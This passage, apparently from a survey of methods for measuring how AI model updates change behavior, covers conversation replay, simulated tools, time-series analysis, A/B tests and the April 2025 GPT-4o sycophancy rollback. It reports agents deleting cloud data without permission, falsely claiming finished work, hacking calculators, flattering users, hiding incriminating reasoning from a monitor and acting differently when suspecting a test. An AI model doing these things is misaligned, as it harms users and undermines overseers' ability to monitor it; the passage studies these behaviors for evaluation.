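Live rates also change while the model's name stays the same. Williams and colleagues compared how much weekly rates varied within each deployment and between adjacent deployments, excluding GPT-5.4 because its data covered too short a period. The median variation was larger within deployments than between adjacent ones. Variation between deployments was larger only in the most variable categories, those above the 75th percentile.

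This is a serious problem for before-and-after comparisons, because a typical category could shift as much in weeks with no release as it did at a release. Williams and colleagues caution that OpenAI updated the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message) and made other adjustments during these periods, so some of the "within-deployment" variation may come from changes to the product rather than to its users. Chance probably also contributes. A sample of 200,000 conversations spread over GPT-5's 14 weeks gives about 14,000 a week, in which a behavior with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear once or twice.

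The researchers drew their openings from a long period to cover seasonal changes. They now think the most recent conversations might give better forecasts.

### Coding agents and simulated tools

Replay is harder for an agent, a model that acts through tools instead of only writing replies. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send network requests hundreds of times in one task. Recreating everything it could access is often impractical, and giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

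Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 Codex tasks by OpenAI employees for which a copy of the code could be recovered. The simulator could consult the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had them all, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the simulation may be least reliable when the new model takes a very different path from the old one, because the original run is then less useful.

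OpenAI has since used simulated tools for several releases. It grades misbehavior from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a level-3 rate of 0.01% in replayed conversations for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more level-3 actions than GPT-5.5, and it saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use. This agreement is better evidence for the method than the judge's failure to spot simulated runs, because it concerns the misbehavior itself.

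The replay for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, covered 54,218 tasks. OpenAI found 34 replies at level 3 or above for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a fall of 53%. Both models continued the same tasks, so a change in users' requests cannot explain the difference. However, some of the fall might be due to OpenAI's monitor missing more of Astra's misbehavior. The monitor relied on the chain of thought to identify misbehavior, and other tests in the same system card found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there.

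Astra's reasoning also referred to being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use. When OpenAI kept only tasks where neither model voiced this suspicion, the fall was about 57%, so voiced suspicion does not account for the improvement, although the models may have suspected a test without saying so.

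In ordinary chat, replayed conversations had been harder to tell from real ones. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it flagged 5.4% of live conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations.

### Replay with public conversations

Outside researchers cannot sample OpenAI's private traffic, but they can replay the openings of conversations from WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024. Contributors received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their chats. The full chats also record how those models behaved over time.

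Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each reply to 100,000 WildChat openings. The resulting estimates differed from live rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private openings. The WildChat results correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, which is above chance but a weak basis for judging a single release.

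Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* and found that 95% of the forecasts came within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. WildChat openings also brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in live use, although the behavior did not exist when people wrote those messages. Replay can therefore reveal a new behavior even when the old conversations contain no example of it.

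In six categories connected with tools and longer tasks, such as false claims to have finished the work, forecast errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. Around two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, so the sample contains little of the work people now give to agents.

Outsiders usually cannot read a model's chain of thought either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behavior only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. This is expected, because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

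### New uses for a more capable model

Old conversations don't include tasks that people attempt only after a model can handle them, so replay can't test some of the requests that a better model attracts.

The GPT-5.4 results are somewhat reassuring. Changed inputs alone would have caused errors of no more than about 2.5-fold, and an audit of live traffic found no new kind of misbehavior. Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new kind could be without being noticed. One that occurred in 2.86 of every 100,000 conversations would appear about 20 times in 700,000, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten such kinds, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%. This assumes that the audit would detect anything that appears at least ten times. There is little evidence for that assumption, because calculator hacking was the only new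 misbehavior available to test it on, and the researchers already knew about it.

The study was also unlikely to capture many new uses. The live sample for GPT-5.4 began seven days after the release and ended two weeks later, so it missed habits that take months to form. It excluded API traffic, Codex and attached files, where people might be especially likely to try new kinds of work. The change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 was a modest step within one series, and Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence of robustness to "step-changes in model affordances", meaning sudden additions to what a model can do.

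Replays can also miss rare failures, even when the inputs stay the same. OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Sampling risky conversations more heavily, then correcting for the oversampling, could make rarer behavior measurable. But Williams and colleagues warn that this would still miss a new behavior if the openings of the old conversations did not provoke it.

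## Chatbot logs: reading a version change from behavior over time

Replay requires a working copy of the model, but often an analyst has only the logs of a chatbot whose users all switched to a new version on the same day. With no group still on the old version for comparison, the analyst has to rely on timing. If a behavior followed a steady trend for months and departed from it in the week of the switch, the new version is an obvious possible cause.

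### Level, trend, jump and change of slope

The standard tool is the interrupted time series. Let Y_t be the rate of a behavior in week t and T the week of the switch. Let S_t be 0 before the switch and 1 from then on. The model is

Y_t = β₀ + β₁t + β₂S_t + β₃(t − T)S_t + e_t.

Here β₀ is the level at the start, β₁ is the weekly trend under the old version, β₂ is the jump at the switch, β₃ is the change in slope afterwards, and e_t is noise. The estimated effect t − T weeks after the switch is β₂ + β₃(t − T), which is the gap between the new trend line and the old one extended past the switch.

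Modeling the trend is better than taking a before-and-after difference. Suppose a rate rises by 0.1 points a month for a year, and a version switch halfway through has no effect. The average for the last six months is still 0.6 points above the average for the first six. In the model, β₁ accounts for that rise, and the estimated effect of the switch is correctly zero.

In the invented chatbot example, suppose the old version's rate had been flat at 2.0%. On the day of the switch, the rate drops to 1.0% while people are still asking their old questions. As they bring harder requests, it climbs by 0.1 points a week and reaches 2.2% after twelve weeks. The jump of −1.0 points is the fixed-input effect on old inputs, and the change of slope is +0.1 points a week. The total effect after twelve weeks is +0.2 points.

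That reading assumes that the old line would have continued and that nothing else changed at that date. The assumption is safer for the jump than for the slope, because only another sudden change could produce a jump, while anything that starts around the same time and builds gradually, such as an exam season, could change the slope. If exams brought the harder requests, the climb would wrongly appear in the model as an effect of the release.

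*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) found that the trend in petition outcomes seemed to steepen after the platform began testing an AI writing tool, but it also steepened in countries without the tool. An analyst with data only from countries with the tool might have attributed the change to the AI.

The switch date can be wrong too. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes daily questions put to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. On six days in September 2026, the model gave a different training cutoff date and wrote comments that were about 16% longer. Anthropic had probably served a different model or configuration under the same name.

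### Do new versions narrow what people talk about?

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for a break in what users write. Replay cannot measure this outcome because no model produces it, so a version change has only a total effect on it.

Qiu and colleagues worry about a loop in which people pick up opinions from a chatbot and developers train the next version on what people write, so that each side's own views come back to it and are mistaken for new evidence. In their formal model, one AI and N − 1 people estimate an unknown number. The AI gives each person's belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the double counting compounds and the group becomes confident of a wrong answer. With 100 people and equal weights, any weight above about 0.1 is enough. They treat a loss of diversity in people's ideas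 as an early sign of this, and predict that the loss speeds up when developers release a version trained on newer human data.

They tested the prediction on WildChat, the public chat collection described earlier, which contained 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over about a year. They removed 97,809 conversations whose first 75 characters matched those of more than 75 others, since most of these came from people using the site as a free back end for their own software. They then used a language model to list the concepts in each conversation, and arranged about 5.4 million concepts in a tree, with specific ideas at the tips and broad clusters near the root. Their main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

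Their measure, lineage diversity, draws two concepts u and v at random from users' messages and finds the smallest cluster that contains both. If |𝒯| is the size of the whole tree and |𝒯_uv| the size of that cluster,

D = 1 − log E[|𝒯| / |𝒯_uv|] / log |𝒯|.

D is 1 if every pair meets only at the root, and 0 if all the concepts are identical. The formula takes the average before the logarithm, so close matches count heavily. For example, if one pair in a thousand is identical and the rest are unrelated, D falls from 1 to about 0.45. A modest number of near-identical requests, including those from templates too rare for the filter to catch, could therefore lower D substantially.

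Qiu and colleagues dated each switch by the day WildChat's site changed models, which usually came later than OpenAI's release. They fitted a curve to the data on each side of the date and tested whether the slopes differed, a method called a regression kink design. Three switches had enough data. WildChat has no GPT-4 conversations from July to November 2023, which apparently ruled out a fourth, from GPT-4-0314 to GPT-4-1106-preview.

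| Switch to | Main measure | Other measures and filters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 | Turns downward (p < 0.05) | Significant on all five |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 | Turns downward (p < 0.05) | Significant on one of five; topic entropy turns upward (p = 0.06) |
| GPT-4-0125-preview | Turns downward (p < 0.05) | Also downward on depth diversity and topic entropy |

All three turns were downward, as predicted, and the result for GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 is especially consistent. The overall trends fit the prediction less well. Over the whole period, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell significantly in GPT-4 conversations but rose significantly in GPT-3.5 conversations. If a feedback loop were narrowing people's ideas, diversity should not have risen among users of the more basic model. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have moved some kinds of work between the two models, but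 they doubt that this explains a difference in moral and political topics.

A kink at the switch is weaker evidence of a cause than they argue. They reason that confounders almost always change smoothly, but the user base can start to change at the switch itself. They describe WildChat as free of self-selection, yet *WildChat* (2024) explains that the site drew its users with free access, and a newer model may well attract different people. Rates in the GPT-5 study also moved about as much within deployments as between them, so it would help to run the kink test on many dates with no switch and count how often it finds a kink of the same size.

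To deal with changes in who was using the site, Qiu and colleagues ran a second analysis on the most active 1% of users, controlling for user identity, date, language, conversation length and other factors. They estimated how diversity changed with the number of switches that had already happened. All six versions of the analysis gave a negative estimate, but only two were significant (topic entropy, p = 0.035, and Jaccard distance, p = 0.030). The researchers treat both of these measures as secondary because neither takes the tree into account. The main measure had p = 0.07.

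Qiu and colleagues interpret this estimate as an acceleration in the loss of diversity. But when a count that rises by one at each switch is included alongside a linear trend, its coefficient measures a lasting drop in level. The estimate is therefore closer to β₂ than to β₃, and the two analyses test related but different predictions.

The filter also affects the result. Support for the hypothesis grew when the researchers restored the templated conversations, although those mostly come from software and have little to do with anyone's beliefs.

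Even a well-established kink would not prove that the feedback loop exists. A new version may also differ in its style, refusals or skill at particular tasks, and any of these could change what people bring to it. Testing the part of the theory in which the model learns from its users would require comparing versions that differ in little besides their newer human data. Qiu and colleagues call their results early-stage evidence and recommend randomized experiments, perhaps with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies.

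*Worth the Wait?* (2026) uses a larger WildChat release that runs to July 2025 and includes GPT-4o and o1, so more model switches can now be studied. But *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily conversations late in that period, and warns that WildChat identifies people only by a hashed IP address, which is much less reliable than an account login.

### A rise in disempowering conversations with Claude

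An outcome that depends on both the user and the model is even harder to attribute. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied "disempowerment potential", meaning a conversation's potential to lead people to hold false beliefs, hand their moral judgments to the AI, or let it make personal decisions for them. Examples include a chatbot confirming a user's delusion of being watched or writing all of a user's romantic messages. In one week of December 2025, the most common severe form, distortion of reality, appeared in 0.076% of Claude.ai conversations.

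Anthropic deletes ordinary conversations after a limited time, so the researchers measured the trend in conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. They sampled 563,612 of these from October 2024 to November 2025, about 43,000 for each full month. Claude Opus 4.5 applied the same definitions to every month, which rules out a change in the grading standard. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

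Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out shortly before that sharp rise. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the release alone cannot fully explain the rise, because the rate climbed over several months instead of jumping at the release. In the notation above, they observed a change in slope (β₃) with little change in level (β₂).

That counts against a large immediate effect on everyone. It is weaker evidence against a model effect in general, because Claude's users do not all switch versions on the same day. Even in December 2025, only about 60% of the sampled conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5. If users switch gradually, a pure fixed-input effect will also look like a slope.

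Changes in topic explain at most part of the rise. The six riskiest areas, which include mental health and personal relationships, made up a growing share of the rated conversations, but the rate within those areas also rose. Sharma and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.92 between how common mental health conversations were in a given month and how often they were disempowering. This adds little evidence, because any two series that climb over the same fourteen months tend to be strongly correlated.

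Changes in users are harder to rule out. Signs of vulnerability, such as acute distress, rose more than any other risk factor, and moderate cases reached about 4% of the sample. The researchers suspect that users had grown comfortable confiding in Claude, or that more vulnerable people had begun to leave ratings. They doubt that people's lives had become so much harder within a year.

A better model could also raise the rate by giving people less to complain about. If complaints about broken code disappear, everything else makes up a larger share of the ratings. In the published figures, thumbs down fell from 24.3% of ratings in October 2024 to 16.3% a year later. If the only change was that people stopped reporting failures unrelated to disempowerment, the pool of ratings shrank by roughly a tenth, which would lift a rate of 4.0% to about 4.4%. That seems too small to explain a sharp increase,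 though the mix of satisfied raters may have changed too.

Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the trend to any model version. Anthropic says in its summary of the study that sycophancy has declined with each generation of its models, even though sycophantic agreement is the most common way its models distort users' sense of reality. As in the invented example, conversations could get worse while models improve if people bring more of the requests that every version handles badly. The data are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it.

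### What OpenAI's 65% to 80% measures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains three sets of figures, each with its own inputs, though its claim about the October 3 update looks more like a direct measurement of the model.

| | Undesired responses in live traffic, against the August 15 version | Failures on a hard test set, August 15 version → new version | Undesired responses rated by clinicians, against GPT-4o |
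|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | −65% | 73% → 8% | −39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | −65% | 23% → 9% | −52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about −80% | 50% → 3% | −42% |

The headline range comes from the live-traffic column. OpenAI describes these figures as improvements it observed in production "as we launched the new model", so they are most naturally read as before-and-after differences. It does not give the exact weeks, but the later period can be no longer than the 24 days between the update and the announcement. For two of the rows, the wording could also mean that OpenAI ran both versions on the same recent traffic, which would make those figures fixed-input effects. The self-harm figure is more clearly a before-and-after difference, because OpenAI attributes it to the new model together with "additional safeguards".

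Those safeguards break the assumption that nothing else changed. In late September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI had begun testing a system that sends sensitive messages to a different model mid-chat (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI had also expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. A person in distress in October might have received a better answer because another model wrote it, which would help that person but provide little evidence about the updated default model.

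The test scores isolate the model's effect because both versions faced the same conversations, but they probably exaggerate the improvement on ordinary conversations. OpenAI built the tests around cases where its existing models were falling short, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A model's replies vary from one attempt to the next, so a set chosen for past failures will include some that happened by chance, and even the old version might do better on a second try. The clinicians' ratings avoid automated grading, but they use GPT-4o as the baseline, so they cannot confirm a 65% fall from the August version of GPT-5. The clinicians also agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

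All three comparisons favor the new model, and the improvement on fixed inputs is large enough that selection is unlikely to explain all of it. The size of the effect in live traffic is much less certain. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and warns that small differences in how it detects such rare conversations can change the results significantly.

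### Data that would separate the explanations

A stable panel follows the same users before and after a version switch. Comparing each user's earlier and later behavior removes the effect of new people arriving. This would help most with the Claude trend, where the ratings may have come from different people each month. However, a panel cannot separate a change in the model from a change in its users' habits, and it leaves out anyone who quits, perhaps because of the new version.

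Reweighting removes changes in the mix of topics. If w_k is topic k's share of conversations in a fixed reference month and r_k(t) is the rate within that topic in month t, the adjusted rate is

R(t) = Σ_k w_k r_k(t).

For example, suppose personal topics grow from 10% to 20% of conversations and their rate of bad responses rises from 8% to 10%, while the rate for all other topics stays at 0.5%. The overall rate rises from 1.25% to 2.4%. With the old topic shares, it would rise only to 1.45%, so most of the increase came from the change in topic mix. The increase within topics is 0.2 points with the old shares but 0.4 points with the new ones, so the split depends on which change is applied first, as in the four-rate table.

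The same formula works for groups of users, such as newcomers and regulars. It corrects only for differences that the categories capture, so it would miss a shift toward more serious problems within "relationships" if that topic's share stayed the same. And if the new model drew people toward personal topics, reweighting removes part of the model's total effect.

The most informative addition is to keep the old version running for a small, randomly chosen group. If the company gives this group the same hotlines and message routing as everyone else, neither those changes nor outside events will bias the comparison. Comparing groups that switch at different dates can serve a similar purpose, as a later case shows. Holding back a group works less well for sensitive conversations because they are rare. At OpenAI's estimated rate, a million messages from the group would contain only about 100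 with signs of psychosis or mania. It would also be hard to justify leaving people in crisis on a version that had failed 73% of the hard cases. It is safer to measure the model on such conversations by replaying the same recent ones through both versions, while a panel tracks what happens to the users.

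## The April 2025 GPT-4o update: a randomized test that measured user approval

Keeping a random group of users on the old version prevents exam seasons, news and new users from distorting the comparison, but it doesn't help if the company measures the wrong outcome. In April 2025, OpenAI ran a randomized test of an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The people who tried the new version liked it, so OpenAI released it. Within four days, the company began withdrawing the update because it was too sycophantic.

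### The release and the rollback

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's fuller account of the update. To make an update, OpenAI tests many small training changes separately, then combines them in one model. Training includes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and high-scoring responses become more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changes to memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier chats).

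Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As with the interactions in the four-rate tables, testing one change at a time cannot reveal an effect that appears only when the changes are combined. OpenAI tested the combined model before release, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy.

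The offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, as did the trial with a small number of users. OpenAI also has expert testers chat with each candidate model, and some felt that this one's behavior was slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI gave the favorable results more weight than these impressions and released the update.

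OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and it reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was validating people's doubts, fueling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. It changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

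OpenAI then changed its launch process so that problems such as deception or a bad personality can block a release even when user tests look good. The company also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try models early, and announce even minor updates.

### What random assignment settled

OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which a company randomly gives some users the old version (A) and others the new one (B) over the same days, then compares the averages. OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and usage patterns.

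Users were randomly assigned to a version, so the test estimated the new version's total effect on approval and use during the trial. There is no particular reason to doubt that estimate, and people probably liked the update. But the decision to release also depended on how often the model agreed with users when it shouldn't have, which none of these measures recorded. Adding participants would only have made the estimate of approval more precise, without filling that gap.

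OpenAI could have run a better test with the same random assignment by grading a sample of conversations from both groups for unwarranted agreement. This would have measured the update's effect on behavior, including any early change in what users asked. Replaying one set of conversations through both versions would have measured the fixed-input effect.

### Approval of bad advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured both approval and its consequences in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where members vote on who is in the wrong. The forum had blamed the poster, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Without knowing the verdict, participants read a reply that either affirmed their actions or agreed with the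 forum. One of these experiments also varied how human the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds of live chat.

The table gives the estimated effect of a sycophantic reply compared with a critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined disputes, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined disputes, stated author varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
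|---|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

A company that ran this as an A/B test and looked only at the first two rows would release the sycophantic version. Assignment is random for all four rows, so the problem is the choice of outcome.

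The live chat is weaker evidence of harm than the imagined disputes. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report instructing the critical model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" whatever had happened. Nobody had judged who was at fault in these conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologize. Some of the gap in approval may reflect a dislike of being scolded. The experiments had no neutral condition, because readers often took neutral replies as support.

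In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly with unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, then chose one to continue with. A second pass of the model had removed affirming language from the neutral chatbot's replies. Of the participants, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. Because they could have chosen the neutral one, the preference for flattery is more than an aversion to criticism. Those who chose the sycophantic chatbot tended to feel that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to cite useful advice. Still, 45% chose one of the other two, and an average approval score can rise even if a minority that large dislikes the change.

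### Ratings as both reward and test result

The April update was also trained on the same kind of evidence used to test it, which created another problem. Suppose users click thumbs up more often both when an answer is more accurate and when it is more flattering. Training on those clicks can make answers more accurate or more flattering. If a new version gains four points of approval from flattery and loses two by being less accurate, it still scores two points higher in the A/B test. Random assignment cannot correct this, because training has made the new version more flattering, and flattery also raises the ratings used in the test.

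It is uncertain how much the new reward signal contributed. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Measuring the signal's contribution would require training the same model without it and comparing the two. The signal cannot be what causes sycophancy in general, since Cheng and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, before the update. Across the 11 models they tested, from several companies, the average model sided with the user in 51% of disputes where the Reddit forum had blamed the user.

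### Novelty and attachment

Approval can also change over time. People may use something more at first because it is new or confusing, which is called a novelty effect. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a test on Microsoft's msn.com in which a button that had opened the Outlook.com website opened the Mail app instead. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, but the increase shrank rapidly day by day. The researchers believe people kept clicking because they expected the old destination. Microsoft stopped the test early to avoid annoying users further. In the reverse, called a primacy effect, use grows as people get used to a change.

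Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found a novelty effect in chatbots. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, and had them chat every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because the warm versions had lost some appeal and partly because people had come to like the cold ones more. People also became sadder about conversations ending, and did so faster with the warm versions. A one-day test would have overestimated how much people would like a warm chatbot a month later, and missed the growing attachment.

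Sycophancy differs from warmth, however, and its appeal may last longer. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, while their other ratings stayed flat or declined slightly. These users also ended up less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale), a kind of effect that a thumbs-up on a single reply cannot capture. The difference is small and comes from an exploratory measure, and the time people spent with others did not change.

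A release may even change the preferences people use to judge it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human for the next such conversation. Those experiments asked people to choose immediately afterwards, so the researchers then ran a month-long study in collaboration with OpenAI.

### Measuring what users have learned

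A longer A/B test gives users time to change, but does not by itself measure how much they have changed. If the gap between the groups grows over three months, the cause may be that the new version altered its users' habits, or that requests changed with the season. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, faced this problem at Google when they studied whether showing people more ads, or worse ones, taught them to ignore ads. They found it practically impossible to model all the other influences, so they changed the experiment instead.

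Their solution was to give both groups the same version for a period after the test. Any difference in behavior between the groups during that period must come from what users learned during the test. A similar period before the test shows whether the groups were alike to begin with.

The disadvantage is having to wait until the end for an answer. Their second design gives results during the test. Each day, Google randomly picks a new set of people from a large pool that normally gets version A and gives them version B for that day only. It compares them with people who have had B since the start of the test. Both groups have B that day, but only the second group is used to it.

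Here is an illustrative example with two chatbot versions. Suppose the only bad reply is unwarranted approval of a personal decision. When users ask for approval, version A gives it wrongly 10% of the time and version B 20%. At first, such requests make up 20% of messages in both groups, so the rates of bad replies are 2% and 4%. Three months later, a holiday period has raised the share of these requests to 25% among people on A. People on B have also learned that it is a pleasant place to bring their decisions, so their share is 35%. The four rates are now:

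| | Users accustomed to A | Users accustomed to B |
|---|---|---|
| A answers | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| B answers | 5.0% | 7.0% |

The A/B test measures only the 2.5% and 7.0% rates, which differ by 4.5 points. Among users of B, the rate is 5.0% for the newly exposed and 7.0% for the long-exposed, so 2.0 points of the gap come from learning and the other 2.5 from the model. If everyone then returns to A while the holidays continue, the groups' rates are 2.5% and 3.5%. Learning adds only 1.0 point under A because A handles the extra requests better. Based on the top row, a rollback would at first bring the rate down to 3.5% instead of 2.5%.

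The table has the same form as the earlier ones, but here users became used to a randomly assigned version, so the columns differ only because of that exposure.

For routine use, Sadeghi and colleagues recommend a simpler method, which subtracts the gap at the start of the test from the gap late in the test. It needs no special groups and detects learning with fewer users. In the example, it estimates learning at 4.5 − 2.0 = 2.5 points, which is half a point too high because the holiday requests cause more trouble for B than for A. Sadeghi and colleagues think seasonal effects are rarely large enough to matter in practice.

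Hohnhold and colleagues found that learning about ads followed a roughly exponential curve toward a new equilibrium. If L is the eventual learned effect and k the learning rate, the effect after t days is

δ(t) = L(1 − e^(−kt)).

If half the learning takes 30 days, a one-week test captures about 15% of it and a three-month test about 88%. Google's tests usually ran for about three months. They showed strong learned effects on phones, and the company cut the number of ads in its mobile search by about half over two years. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) say in *Focus on the Long-Term* that the method can measure user learning in products other than ads.

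If a chatbot stores information from past conversations, two groups on the same version may get different answers because of that information, even if the users themselves haven't changed. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. Switching memory off for part of each group after the test would help separate the effect of memory from changes in the users. Users may also unlearn their habits once they return to the old version, so the first days after the switch are the most informative. A company that suspects that a version is harming people should not keep them on it for three months to measure the harm.

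### Users who quit during the test

A long test also gives people time to leave, and those who stay may be the ones who like the product. Suppose 100 people use a flattering chatbot. Eighty like it and approve of 70% of its replies, while 20 dislike it and approve of 30%, so average approval is 62%. If half of the people who dislike it quit, average approval among the remaining users rises to about 66%, even though no individual's approval rate has changed.

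Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016), in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, call this survivorship bias and also warn that heavier use can be a bad sign. A search engine that returns worse results gets more searches at first, because people have to try again, but later loses users. A chatbot that misunderstands people could get more messages for the same reason.

For measures such as the number of messages, analysts can include people who quit by counting them as zero. They cannot do this for ratings, so they should report how many people quit each version alongside the scores. Paid studies provide weak evidence about quitting in ordinary use. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 84.3% of people assigned to a chatbot completed all 12 sessions, with no significant difference in dropout between conditions, but they earned a $10 bonus for finishing.

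### The case for user ratings

User ratings still have advantages over written tests. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even if few of them rated anything, OpenAI could collect far more ratings than its staff could produce. Ratings also cover requests that no test author thought of, and OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. User feedback helped expose the problem with the April update within two days of its full release, after the offline evaluations had missed it.

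Ratings are safer to use for finding failures than for deciding which version is better. Reviewers can read a sample of rated conversations, identify what went wrong, and then test both versions for that fault directly. The sample should include conversations with a thumbs-up, because people who enjoyed unwarranted praise have little reason to complain about it.

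## Recommendation systems: test groups that share training data

A randomized test that measures the right outcome can still mislead if its groups interfere with each other. Tests of systems that recommend videos, products or posts often have this problem because the systems retrain during the test on what people watch and click. This data is usually pooled across all users, so each version learns partly from the other version's users.

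### How a version borrows from its rival

Suppose a video site gives half its users the current version, A, and the other half a new version, B.

1. B recommends an unknown video that A would have ignored, and B's users enjoy it.
2. The site adds their viewing records to the common training data.
3. A retrains on those data and learns that people like the video.
4. A starts recommending it to its own users, who enjoy it too.

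A's results improve although its design is the same as before. If A were the only version running, nobody would have found the video.

The goal is to measure the total effect, which is the average result with all users on B minus the average result with all users on A. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2024) defines this effect using two hypothetical histories. Both start from the same trained model, but in one the system then learns only from users on B, and in the other only from users on A. Neither history occurs in an ordinary A/B test, because both groups get models trained on a mixture of data from both.

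In an invented example, people finish 50% of the videos they start when A is the only version in use. B spends some of its recommendations on untested videos. Most of these are unappealing, which lowers its completion rate by 4 percentage points. When all users have B, the good videos it discovers raise the rate by 20 points. Videos lose their appeal after a few weeks, so the site needs a steady supply of new discoveries. In the test, only half the users have B, so it discovers half as many good videos, and these raise the rate by 10 points in both groups.

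| | All users on this version | Half-and-half test with shared data |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 50% | 60% |
| Version B | 66% | 56% |
| B minus A | +16 | −4 |

The test favors A even though B is much better, because both groups benefit from the exploration but only B's users get the bad recommendations it produces. If the site keeps A because of this result, the completion rate will fall from 60% to 50% as the last discoveries become outdated.

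*Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) splits this kind of error into two gaps, one for each version. Here, B scores 10 points lower in the test than it would on its own, and A scores 10 points higher. As a result, B trails A by 4 points in the test, although it would lead by 16 if each version ran on its own.

### Symbiosis bias in theory and in a live test

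Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the error symbiosis bias. In their model, the result for user i, who has version v(i), is

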